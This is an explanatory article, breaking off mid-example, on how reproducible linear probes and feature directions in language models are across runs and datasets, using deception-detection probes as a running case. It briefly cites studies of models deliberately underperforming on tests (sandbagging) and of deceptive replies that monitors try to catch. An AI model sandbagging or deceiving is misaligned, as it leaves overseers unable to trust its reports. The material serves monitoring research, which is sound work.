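# Reproducibility of learned probes and feature directions across runs and datasets

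## Probes, feature directions and what it means to reproduce one

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a reply is deceptive, from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Some researchers want to use probes to detect when a model lies, and others want to use them to show where and how the model represents lying. Training a probe involves arbitrary choices of examples, prompt wording and random seed, and a second team following the same procedure would choose differently. Reproducibility is the extent to which that team would get the same result, and it depends heavily on which result one compares.

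### From activations to a score

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Researchers who need one vector for a whole text usually take the activation at the last token or average the activations across tokens.

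Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying what the layers of a network do, and found that classes became easier to separate the deeper they looked. A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a vector of weights with one entry per coordinate of x, and b is a single number that sets the threshold. The product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A positive score means "deceptive", say, and a negative one "honest". The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two classes, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. Scaled to length one, w is a direction: a unit vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept.

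The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression. It turns the score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and looks for the weights that make the training labels most probable. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, there are almost always infinitely many weight vectors that separate the training set perfectly, so the procedure needs some further reason to prefer one. A penalty on large weights supplies it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use the standard form, which minimises

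−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (α/2) Σ wⱼ²

over n examples with labels y of 0 or 1. The last term is the squared or L2 penalty, and α sets its strength. It shrinks all the weights but hardly ever makes one exactly zero.

The lasso, or L1 penalty, replaces the squares with absolute values, α Σ |wⱼ|. A squared penalty is nearly flat near zero, so a coordinate that helps only slightly keeps a small weight. The absolute value rises at a constant rate away from zero, so a coordinate gets a weight of exactly zero if using it would reduce the loss more slowly than the penalty grows. The lasso therefore selects a short list of features and discards the rest.

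There is also a way to get a direction with no optimisation at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed it for separating true statements from false ones under the name mass-mean probing; most later work calls it the difference-in-means direction. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, subtract, and scale to length one:

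v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

Using v as a classifier also requires a threshold, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) sets at the midpoint between the two classes' average scores.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, and researchers often use latents as candidate features instead of the raw coordinates.

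The usual measure of how well a probe works is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the ranking is largely reversed. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained a probe on factual answers that Gemma 3 27B gave under instructions to be honest or to lie. On a different dataset, where the model's answers contradicted its own estimated beliefs, the AUROC was 0.147, so the probe scored an honest reply above a deceptive one in about 85% of pairs.

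### Comparing two directions

The standard measure of whether two directions match is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Intuition from two or three dimensions misleads here, because in high dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. To see why, rotate the space until u lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and for a random v no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096.

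(Strictly, 1/√d is the root-mean-square value. The average absolute cosine is a little smaller, about 0.8/√d. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives 0.035 as the random baseline for activations of 512 numbers, which fits.)

A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two probes in a large model is far too high to be due to chance, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the two directions are still far from identical. Quoting only one of these facts causes a good deal of confusion.

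A probe's weights and the difference in means also point in quite different directions, even when both come from the same examples. Logistic regression can put weight on a coordinate only because that coordinate cancels noise in another. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained 150 probes on activations from a model's written-out reasoning, to predict which activations would produce the right answer if copied into a run without that reasoning. They compared each probe's weights with its activation pattern, a vector that describes how the activations vary with the probe's score. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference in means were almost the same vector, with a cosine of 0.99.

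### What a second run changes

A run is one complete execution of the procedure that produces a probe, direction or dictionary. "Running it again" can mean several things.

The mildest way to repeat a training run is to change only the random seed. This does very little to a logistic probe with an L2 penalty, because its loss has a single minimum that any good optimiser will find. The seed matters only if it also decides which examples go into training. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a complete retraining on stored activations, with the seed fixed, that gave exactly the same accuracy in all 7,776 combinations of probe and test condition. The paper mainly studies a subtler source of change, the numerical precision and batch size used when extracting activations. The seed matters more for sparse autoencoders, because their training starts from random weights and can reach different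 solutions.

Refitting a probe on a new sample from the same source is a harder test. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each of their probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The AUROC hardly changed, with a median standard deviation of 0.011 across the five held-out parts. The weight vectors changed more. For the least similar pair of the five, the median cosine was 0.82 on Llama and 0.84 on Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their questions, so even 0.82 overstates the similarity to expect between two teams that collect their own data and share no questions.

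Many deception probes learn from the contrast between framing prompts, which are instructions to be honest or dishonest placed around the same text. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes in different configurations on Gemma 2 9B. They found that the choice of framing prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the training dataset explained 2.5%. The datasets were all small collections of simple facts, so the choice of dataset could explain more of the variance if the datasets differed more.

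Transfer tests an existing probe, unchanged, on data it was not trained on, and is easily confused with retraining on new data. The two can give very different results. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), a probe trained on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of only 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A new probe trained on sandbagging replies reached 0.87, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Those directions therefore contained information about sandbagging that the old probe's weights did not capture.

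Finally, the model itself may change. Directions from Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries and those from Qwen 2.5 7B have 3,584, so the cosine between them is undefined. Equal width would not help much, because coordinate 17 in one network does not correspond to coordinate 17 in another that started from different random weights. Without a map between the two spaces, we can compare only decisions and scores across models.

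### One deception probe, trained twice

Suppose a team has 200 factual statements and follows the recipe of Natarajan and colleagues. The model processes each statement twice, once when told to pretend to be an honest person and once when told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The team averages the activations over all but the last five tokens of the statement, so that the probe cannot just learn whether the finished statement is true. To check whether the result reproduces, the team trains probe A on 100 of the statements and probe B on the other 100, and applies both to the same 1,000 new replies, half of them deceptive.

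The probes can be compared by the features each selected (if the team used a lasso or picked latents from a sparse autoencoder), the direction of their weights, their decisions on the 1,000 individual replies, and their overall scores. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others.

Two probes can give practically the same score to every reply even though they share no selected features and their cosine similarity is 0. This can happen when two coordinates of the activation rise and fall together in every reply, and probe A puts all its weight on one while probe B puts all its weight on the other. If the coordinates stop varying together in replies from a new source, A and B may disagree.

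Suppose instead that both probes classify 90% of the 1,000 replies correctly, so each makes 100 mistakes. They could disagree on anywhere from 0 replies, if they make the same mistakes, to 200, if they share none. Likewise, if accuracy on 1,000 replies drops by one percentage point, at least 10 decisions must have changed, but the total could be in the hundreds, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong.

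Probes with the same direction can still make different decisions. If A and B have the same w and differ only in b, they rank the replies in the same order and have the same AUROC, but one may flag twice as many replies as the other.

These cases are invented, but real probes show the same gap between score and direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, looked for it in sentiment probes, using pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics. In the smallest of their Gemma 4 models, a logistic probe classified 98% of the English test messages correctly. The researchers then split the fifteen test topics into two groups, trained a probe on each, and repeated this over twenty splits. The paired probes' weight vectors had an average cosine of only 0.52, compared with 0.86 for difference-in-means directions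 from the same splits. The experiment establishes that near-perfect classification is compatible with weight vectors about 60 degrees apart. It does not establish how often the paired probes would have disagreed about a particular message, because the 98% comes from a separate probe trained on the other ten topics.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports a similar result in a very different system, a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles. Across five seeds, several probes for maze properties were 78–85% accurate but did not recover a stable direction. The sentiment result is cleaner because its classes are evenly balanced, whereas a maze probe can have high accuracy just because most mazes share the property.

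One reason for such results may be that more than one direction works well. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that detects deception, deleted it from the activations, and looked for another. They counted about 20 such directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B, so two probes could both be accurate while using different directions.

### Why the difference matters

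To claim that a direction is how a model represents a concept such as deception, researchers need to be able to reproduce the direction itself. If a fresh set of examples yields a direction 60 degrees away, the original depended at least partly on the examples used to find it. Steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations to change the model's behavior, also requires a reproducible direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that probe weights and contrast vectors sorted medical failures in Llama 3.1 8B into three types almost equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, against about 35% for a random control), but pointed in different directions. Classification accuracy therefore gave no reason to choose one over the other for intervention.

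Getting the same direction back is necessary for an explanation, but not sufficient. In one setting with Yoruba text, Said and colleagues found a "sentiment" direction that reproduced with an agreement of 0.94 between halves of the data. But it had a cosine of 0.997 with the direction separating long messages from short ones, so the procedure had reliably found length, not sentiment.

For monitoring, a reproduced probe mainly has to make the same decisions as the original. If probes A and B flag the same replies, it doesn't matter to the monitor's operators that their weights are perpendicular. But two probes can have the same AUROC and still flag different replies, so a team that retrains its deception monitor and reports an unchanged AUROC has not yet shown that the new version catches the same lies.

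## How agreement between runs is measured

Suppose two runs of the same procedure each select 20 features out of 1,000, and 5 features appear on both lists. How good this agreement is depends on how many shared features chance would produce, and on whether the other 15 features on one list are near-copies of those on the other or unrelated to them. Comparing directions, dictionaries and decisions raises similar problems, and most of the measures below exist because a simpler one gave misleading results.

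### Lists of features

The simplest score is raw overlap, usually measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the example it is 5/35, or 0.14.

Long lists can share many features by chance. Two lists of 500 features drawn at random from the same 1,000 share about 250, for a Jaccard index of about 0.33. Random long lists can therefore score higher than two short lists that share 5 features when chance would produce fewer than one. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024) ask that a stability index have a constant value for random lists and bounds that don't depend on list length or the total number of features.

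Kuncheva's index corrects for chance. If both lists have k features out of n, each feature on one list has a k/n chance of being on a random second list, so two random lists share k²/n features on average. Subtract this from the actual overlap r, and divide by the value the difference would take if the lists were identical:

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

The agreement between two lists of k features, each chosen from the same n features, can be measured by the index (rn − k²)/(k(n − k)), where r is the number of features the lists share. Identical lists score 1, and random lists score 0 on average. If two runs each select 20 of 1000 features and share 5, the index is (5000 − 400)/(20 × 980), or about 0.23. For more than two runs, the overall score is the average of the index over all pairs.

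Colombelli, Kowalski and Recamonde-Mendoza (2021), in *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery*, used the index to compare ways of selecting cancer-related genes. They relied mainly on stability because the methods' AUROCs were often too similar to separate them. They also cited Kuncheva's suggestion that values above 0.5 indicate high stability, a threshold that is only a convention and would require at least 11 shared features out of 20 in our example.

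Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length, and a lasso rarely delivers them. Jiang, Haiminen and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results*, count at least 16 rival measures in the literature, and warn that researchers may be drawn to whichever one makes their method look most stable. To narrow the choice, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set out five properties that a measure should have:

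1. It has a value for any collection of lists, including lists of different lengths.
2. It goes down whenever the selection of features varies more, on average, between runs.
3. Its bounds do not depend on the number of features or on how many a run selects.
4. It reaches its maximum if all the lists are identical, and only then.
5. Its expected value is the same for every procedure that selects at random.

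The Jaccard index lacks property 5 and Kuncheva's index lacks property 1. According to Jiang and colleagues, only the measure that Nogueira and her co-authors proposed has all five. For M runs, let p_f be the share of runs that select feature f, and let k̄ be the average length of the lists. The measure is

Φ = 1 − [(1/n) Σ s_f²] / [(k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)], where s_f² = (M/(M − 1)) · p_f(1 − p_f)

The quantity s_f² is the variance across runs of whether feature f is selected. It is zero if all runs agree about the feature and largest if half of them select it. The denominator is the average variance expected if each run picked its features at random.

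In the running example, 30 features appear on exactly one of the two lists. Each has p_f = 1/2 and s_f² = 1/2, so the average variance is 15/1000 = 0.015. The denominator is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which gives Φ = 0.23 again. The two formulas always agree for two lists of equal length. If the second run had selected only 10 features, 5 of them shared, Kuncheva's index would be undefined, while Φ would be 0.32. *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) notes that the measure also has the advantage of coming with confidence intervals and a hypothesis test, which can be used to check whether two methods differ in stability by more than chance would explain.

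Jiang and colleagues tested whether stability is connected to finding the right features, using 17,600 simulated datasets in which only six features affected the outcome. They applied the lasso and three other selection methods, and computed Φ from each method's lists on 100 datasets of the same kind. Stability fell as the rate of falsely selected features rose, while prediction error showed no clear relationship to that rate. In the two hardest settings, a method based on random forests (averages of many decision trees) had the lowest prediction error at every dataset size. It also missed more of the six real features than any other method did, and in some cases missed all of them.

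This is decent evidence that low stability is a warning sign. High stability is much weaker evidence of success, because a procedure that always returns the first 20 features, whatever the data, gets a perfect stability score of 1.

All of these measures go by a feature's identity, so they treat two almost identical features as completely different. If a dictionary has two latents that are active on nearly the same texts, and each run picks one of them more or less at random, the lists will differ although the information in them hardly does. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, repair this by giving credit for near-duplicates. They first set a threshold for similarity, such as an absolute correlation of 0.9. They then count the features found only on list A that have a near-duplicate among the features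 found only on list B, count again in the other direction, and add the smaller of the two counts to the overlap:

(overlap + smaller count − chance value) / (√(k_A k_B) − chance value)

Here k_A and k_B are the lengths of the lists. The chance value depends on how similar the features are to each other, so it has no general formula. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it from 10,000 pairs of random lists.

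Taking the smaller count matters when the lists differ in length. Otherwise a list of 40 near-copies of one feature could get a perfect score against a list containing only that feature.

In the running example, suppose every feature has exactly one near-duplicate, and 10 of the 15 unshared features on each list have their near-duplicate on the other list. The adjusted overlap is then 15 and the chance value is about 0.8, so the score rises from 0.23 to 0.74. Bommert and Rahnenführer tried three other ways of crediting near-duplicates and got nearly the same values. They recommend the simple count because it is among the fastest to compute.

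The adjustment only accounts for one-to-one similarity between features. Three features on list A may together carry the same information as two quite different features on list B, but Bommert and Rahnenführer concede that every existing measure would give these lists a low stability score. This is a serious limitation for language models, where information about a concept is usually spread over many coordinates.

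### Single directions

A probe with an L2 penalty puts some weight on nearly every coordinate, so it produces no list to compare. One compares the directions instead, by cosine similarity. Split-half agreement estimates how similar the directions from two samples would be when only one sample is available. Divide the data at random into two halves, estimate a direction from each, take the cosine between them, and average over B such divisions:

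r = (1/B) Σ d(S_b) · d(S′_b)

where S_b and S′_b are the halves in division b and d(S) is the unit direction estimated from S. A single division could be lucky or unlucky, which is why one averages over many.

The measured agreement depends on whether the data are divided by topic or by individual message pair. In the most thorough application of the method to language models so far, a study of sentiment, Said and colleagues had four pairs of messages on each topic and kept all four in the same half. If they had split a topic's pairs across both halves, both directions would have picked up the peculiarities of that topic, and the agreement would have been too high.

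Even a careful split understates reproducibility in one respect, because each direction comes from only half the data. To correct for this, think of each estimated difference in means as a signal common to all samples plus noise peculiar to one. In high dimensions, the noise in one half is nearly perpendicular both to the signal and to the noise in the other half. The cosine between the halves is therefore about S/(S + N), where S and N are the squared lengths of signal and noise. Doubling the data halves N, so two directions from full-size samples should have a cosine of S/(S + N/2). Written in terms of r, this is

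g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

which is the Spearman–Brown correction, named after two psychologists who derived it in 1910 for test scores. An agreement of 0.85 becomes 0.92, and an agreement of 0.10 becomes 0.18. (The generalizability coefficient extends the idea to data that vary in several ways at once, such as examples and prompts.)

The same reasoning works for any amount of data, so a team can use it to estimate how much data it would need. If r is the agreement between the two halves, the expected agreement with m times as many examples as one half contains is mr/(1 + (m − 1)r). Said and colleagues' halves had about 30 pairs each, and in their smallest model r was 0.852 for English and 0.101 for Yoruba. Reaching an agreement of 0.9 would take about 47 pairs in English and about 2,400 in Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is very rough because r itself is uncertain, but even the upper end of r's confidence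 interval implies more than 600 pairs.

Noise also matters when comparing two directions that might really be different, such as a sentiment direction from original texts and one from translations. If the underlying directions are identical but both estimates are noisy, the cosine between the estimates will still be below 1. Under the same assumptions, its expected value is

h = √(g(r_A) · g(r_X))

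where r_A and r_X are the split-half agreements of the two directions. Psychologists call this effect attenuation. In Said and colleagues' smallest model, the direction from native Hausa texts had r = 0.703, and the one from human translations of English texts had r = 0.332. The expected cosine is then 0.64 even if both estimate the same thing. The observed cosine was 0.46. Compared with 1, that looks like clear evidence of two different directions. Compared with 0.64, it could easily be noise, as the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.35 to 0.70.

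The cosine between two directions can exceed h, although h is often called a ceiling. When Said and colleagues translated the native texts into English and back, the cosine between the original and round-trip directions exceeded h in all fifteen comparisons (0.89 against 0.81 in the same model, for example). The round-trip texts keep the quirks of the originals, so the noise in the two estimates is not independent.

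Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, show why the cosine between two directions should be compared with a ceiling, in this case each direction's agreement with itself across split halves of the data. They told language models how costly a missed diabetes diagnosis was relative to a false alarm, and estimated one direction for raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 and another for raising the cost of a false alarm by the same amount. If the models represented the costs correctly, the two directions should have differed. In the first 30 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between them was close to the ceiling, so the activations seem to reflect the size of the number and not which error it applies to. Liu and colleagues did not correct the ceiling for the half-size samples used to compute it,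 so it is a little too low and a cosine can come close to it a little too easily.

### Sentiment directions in three languages

Said and colleagues measured split-half agreement for English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, they ran 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages through three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 and through Jacaranda Health's AfroLlama model.

A model has dozens of layers, and some will show high agreement by luck. If a researcher picks the layer with the highest agreement and reports that same figure, it will be too high. Said and colleagues therefore chose the layer using ten of the topics and measured agreement on the other fifteen, which they split into groups of seven and eight in 100 random ways. They also trained a logistic probe at the chosen layer on the ten topics and tested it on the fifteen. The table gives the split-half agreement of the difference-in-means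 direction at the final token, with the probe's accuracy in parentheses. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 (98.3%) | 0.703 (76.7%) | 0.101 (62.5%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 (100%) | 0.762 (80.8%) | 0.399 (68.3%) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 (99.2%) | 0.598 (80.8%) | 0.185 (62.5%) |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 (96.7%) | 0.589 (86.7%) | 0.329 (74.2%) |

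English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest in every model. Said and colleagues repeated the procedure with twenty different divisions of the topics into groups of ten and fifteen, and the order held in all 77 cases where they could measure all three languages. These cases are weaker evidence than 77 independent tests would be, because all the divisions reuse the same texts. The agreement values were much less stable than the order. In the smallest model, agreement for Yoruba ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 across the divisions, and the procedure selected twelve different layers.

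Every probe in the table did better than chance, including the one for Yoruba in the smallest model, where the interval for the agreement includes zero. Said and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction does not imply a reproducible direction. The conclusion is right, but the Yoruba results are not the best evidence for it, because 62.5% accuracy is low. English in AfroLlama with activations averaged over all tokens is a more convincing case, since the probe was 91.7% accurate but the direction had an agreement of only 0.46. This may be because different topics offer different cues that work about equally well.

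Averaging over tokens gave lower agreement than using the final token for English and Hausa in all four models, while the results for Yoruba were mixed. Averaging also produced the "sentiment" direction from the previous section that was really a direction for message length. To detect such cases, Said and colleagues estimated a length direction by contrasting pairs above and below the median word count, and ruled out any layer where the absolute cosine between the length and sentiment directions was 0.15 or more. Without this rule, the procedure would have picked the misleading "sentiment" direction, from layer 2 of AfroLlama, because its agreement on the selection topics was 0.94. No layer qualified under the rule, and when the limit was 0.20, one layer qualified with an agreement of only 0.385.

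Searching for the highest agreement therefore selected the wrong direction. The choice of 0.15 as the limit also affects the result. Varying the limit from 0.10 to 0.25 changed the selected layer, or whether one was available, in 8 of the 24 combinations of model, language and token method. A check for length also can't detect other surface properties, such as punctuation or particular words.

Logistic probe weights reproduced less well than differences in means in all 23 combinations that passed the length check, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. At the final token, agreement between probe weights was between 0.40 and 0.68 in English and between −0.02 and 0.18 in Yoruba. However, the comparison somewhat favors the difference in means, because Said and colleagues chose the layers for its stability and used one fixed penalty throughout.

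In the table, agreement was highest for English, which averaged 1.1 tokens per word, lower for Hausa (1.8–2.0) and lowest for Yoruba (2.6–2.9). Three languages are too few to show that directions are less reproducible when the model breaks words into more pieces, and testing four models on the same three doesn't add more languages. Languages with more tokens per word also tend to be rarer in the training data, which could explain the pattern instead. The study covers a single concept, and each language's texts came from three writers who worked on separate topics, so a direction that seems to change with the topic may be changing with the writer. These limits don't weaken the case for measuring agreement separately from accuracy, but the particular values may not carry over to concepts like deception.

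### Subspaces and dictionaries

Some procedures return several directions per run, and comparing them one by one can hide perfect agreement. Suppose run A returns two perpendicular directions, and run B returns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees within their plane. The two planes are identical, but every cosine between a direction from A and a direction from B is 0.71 in absolute value.

Principal angles avoid this by comparing the planes, or subspaces, themselves. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until one subspace runs out. If the columns of matrices U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV, which standard software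 computes directly. In the example of the rotated plane, both cosines are 1.

The smallest principal angle is a poor summary of how well two subspaces agree, because it reflects only their best-matching pair of directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.016, but the best-matching pair from two random 100-dimensional subspaces has a cosine of about 0.31. The average squared cosine over all the principal angles is a safer summary. For random m-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it is about m/d, or 0.024 here. Comparing subspaces suits results like those of Boxo and colleagues, who found many deception-detecting directions in a single model, because a second run might find different directions in the same subspace.

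Researchers want to interpret each latent of a sparse autoencoder by itself, so they measure agreement between individual directions. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, they must first decide which latents to compare across runs.

One could simply pair each latent in dictionary A with its nearest neighbor in dictionary B. But several latents in A may then claim the same latent in B. Suppose the cosines are as follows:

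| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Nearest neighbors give A1 and A2 the same partner, B1, and an average cosine of 0.93. This average does not reflect the fact that B2 has no counterpart in A. One-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner and uses the assignment π that maximizes Σ cos(a_i, b_π(i)). Here it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and the average falls to 0.58. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possibility, in time that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. The agreement score is then either the average cosine of the matched pairs or the share of pairs above a threshold such as 0.7. The share depends heavily on the threshold, so shares from papers that use different thresholds are not comparable.

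One-to-one matching can be too strict. If dictionary A splits a concept between two latents and dictionary B has one latent for it, at least one of A's latents will be poorly matched, even though both dictionaries cover the concept. Reporting nearest-neighbor and one-to-one figures together is useful because a large gap between them indicates that latents are splitting or merging, while low values on both mean that some latents are missing altogether.

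### Decisions on individual cases

For decisions, the natural measure is the share of cases on which two probes differ. If the probes have error rates e_A and e_B, and both are wrong on a share e_AB of the cases, then

disagreement = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

because two probes with a yes-or-no output disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. For two probes with 90% accuracy this is 0.2 − 2e_AB. As e_AB falls from 0.1 to 0, disagreement covers the range from 0 to 20% in the earlier example. If the mistakes are independent, e_AB is 0.01 and the probes disagree on 18% of cases, which is almost the maximum.

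Raw disagreement has the same defect as raw overlap between lists. Suppose two monitors each flag 1% of replies and never flag the same one. They disagree on only 2% of replies, so one could truthfully report 98% agreement. But two monitors that flagged 1% of replies at random would also agree on about 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each probe flags. For these two monitors, κ is −0.01. For the two probes with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes, κ is 0.64 if half the cases are positive and each probe flags half of them. Kuncheva's index is in fact the same formula, applied to the decision to select or reject each feature.

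Two probes may disagree partly because of their thresholds rather than what they have learned. Setting both thresholds to flag the same share of replies and counting again separates the two effects. For monitors that rarely flag anything, the most informative measure is then the Jaccard index of the flagged replies. Longer lists overlap more by chance, which raises the index, but this hardly matters at such low rates because two random monitors that each flag 1% of replies would score only about 0.005.

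## Why feature selection changes from sample to sample

Suppose a team selects 20 features using 100 labeled examples, then repeats the procedure on another 100 examples from the same source. The second list may be almost entirely different, even if the procedure is deterministic and every label is correct. This happens partly because each sample gives only a noisy estimate of how useful a feature is, and partly because many features carry nearly the same information. The lasso in particular can also select a useless feature no matter how much data it has.

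### Noise in the ranking

The simplest way to select features is to compute each one's correlation with the label and keep those with the largest absolute values. Suppose that 20 of 4,096 features have a true correlation of 0.2 with the label, the rest have none, and all the features are independent within each class. A team with 100 examples, half from each class, keeps the top 20.

To find out how many of these are real, we need to know how far a measured correlation r strays from the true one. Fisher's transformation makes this easy:

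z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany point out in *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) that the measured z is approximately normal around its true value, with a variance of 1/(n − 3) regardless of the true correlation. For n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.102. A true correlation of 0.2 gives z = 0.203, so the real features are on average only 2.0 standard deviations above zero.

The cutoff that 20 features are expected to pass is 2.88 standard deviations, or a measured correlation of 0.28. A useless feature passes it, in either direction, with probability 0.0040, so about 4,076 × 0.0040 = 16.2 useless features are expected to pass. A real feature passes if its measured value is at least 0.88 standard deviations above its true value, which has probability 0.189, so about 20 × 0.189 = 3.8 real features are expected to pass. Only about 4 of the 20 selected features are therefore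 real.

A second sample gives each feature the same chances again, independently. The expected number of real features on both lists is 20 × 0.189², or 0.71, and the expected number of useless ones is 4,076 × 0.0040², or 0.06. The two lists therefore share 0.8 features on average, and Kuncheva's index is about 0.03. Repeating the calculation for larger samples gives:

| Examples | Cutoff (measured correlation) | Real features among the top 20 | Features shared by two lists |
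|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 0.18 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 19.8 | 19.6 |

At n = 100, the cutoff is about 0.28, which is higher than any true correlation in the example. Every feature on the list therefore has a measured correlation above its true one, which is at most 0.2. When features are selected for their high measured correlations, those measurements are weak evidence that the true correlations are also high.

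The same problem occurs in gene studies, often with even fewer examples. *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2007) describes a calculation with 20,000 genes, of which 200 really differ twofold between two groups of patients. With five patients per group, 182 of the 200 top-ranked genes are false positives. Cutting the share of false positives to 5% takes 56 patients per group.

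### Features that carry the same information

Real features are rarely independent. If two features have a correlation of 0.95 and predict the label equally well, a ranking by correlation with the label will usually keep or drop both, because chance variation in a sample mostly affects them in the same way. The lasso usually keeps only one, because the other then adds very little to the prediction.

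Which of the two features the method keeps depends on chance variation in the sample. If they are exactly equally good, it picks each half the time, and collecting more data doesn't change that. If one has a true correlation of 0.20 with the label and the other 0.19, more data makes the method more likely to pick the better one, but only slowly. If the two features have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, the difference between their measured correlations with the label has a standard deviation of about √(2(1 − 0.95)/n), so it takes roughly 2,700 examples for the better feature to have the higher measured correlation 95% of the time. In the previous case, 1,000 examples were enough to recover nearly all the real features.

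Suppose the useful features fall into 20 groups of equally good near-duplicates, and the lasso picks one feature from each group at random. With two features per group, two runs share 10 of their 20 features on average. With five per group, they share 4. The predictions hardly change in either case. If the researcher knows the groups, a penalty that keeps or drops whole groups avoids this random choice.

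If two features are identical, the lasso penalty is the same whether one gets a weight of 1 or each gets ½. The squared penalty is 1² = 1 in the first case and ½² + ½² = ½ in the second, so minimizing it spreads the weight evenly. The resulting weights are more reproducible, but they don't narrow the features down to a short list.

### A requirement of the lasso

Near-duplicates at least leave the lasso with a useful feature, whichever one it picks. It can also select a feature that has no place in the true model at all. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens in linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of some relevant features plus noise. They call their requirement the irrepresentable condition:

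|C_jS · C_SS⁻¹ · sign(β_S)| < 1 for every irrelevant feature j

Here S is the set of relevant features and C_SS contains their correlations with each other. C_jS contains the correlations of feature j with the relevant features, and sign(β_S) lists the signs of their true weights as +1 or −1.

We predict the irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by ordinary regression, flip the sign of each coefficient whose feature has a negative true weight, and add up the results. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Otherwise, the relevant features "represent" the irrelevant one too well, and the lasso can use it as a substitute for several of them at once.

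Zhao and Yu's smallest example has three features. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are independent, and the third is mostly a mixture of them:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise. All three have variance 1. The label is y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + noise, so x₃ is irrelevant once x₁ and x₂ are known. But ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, which violates the condition.

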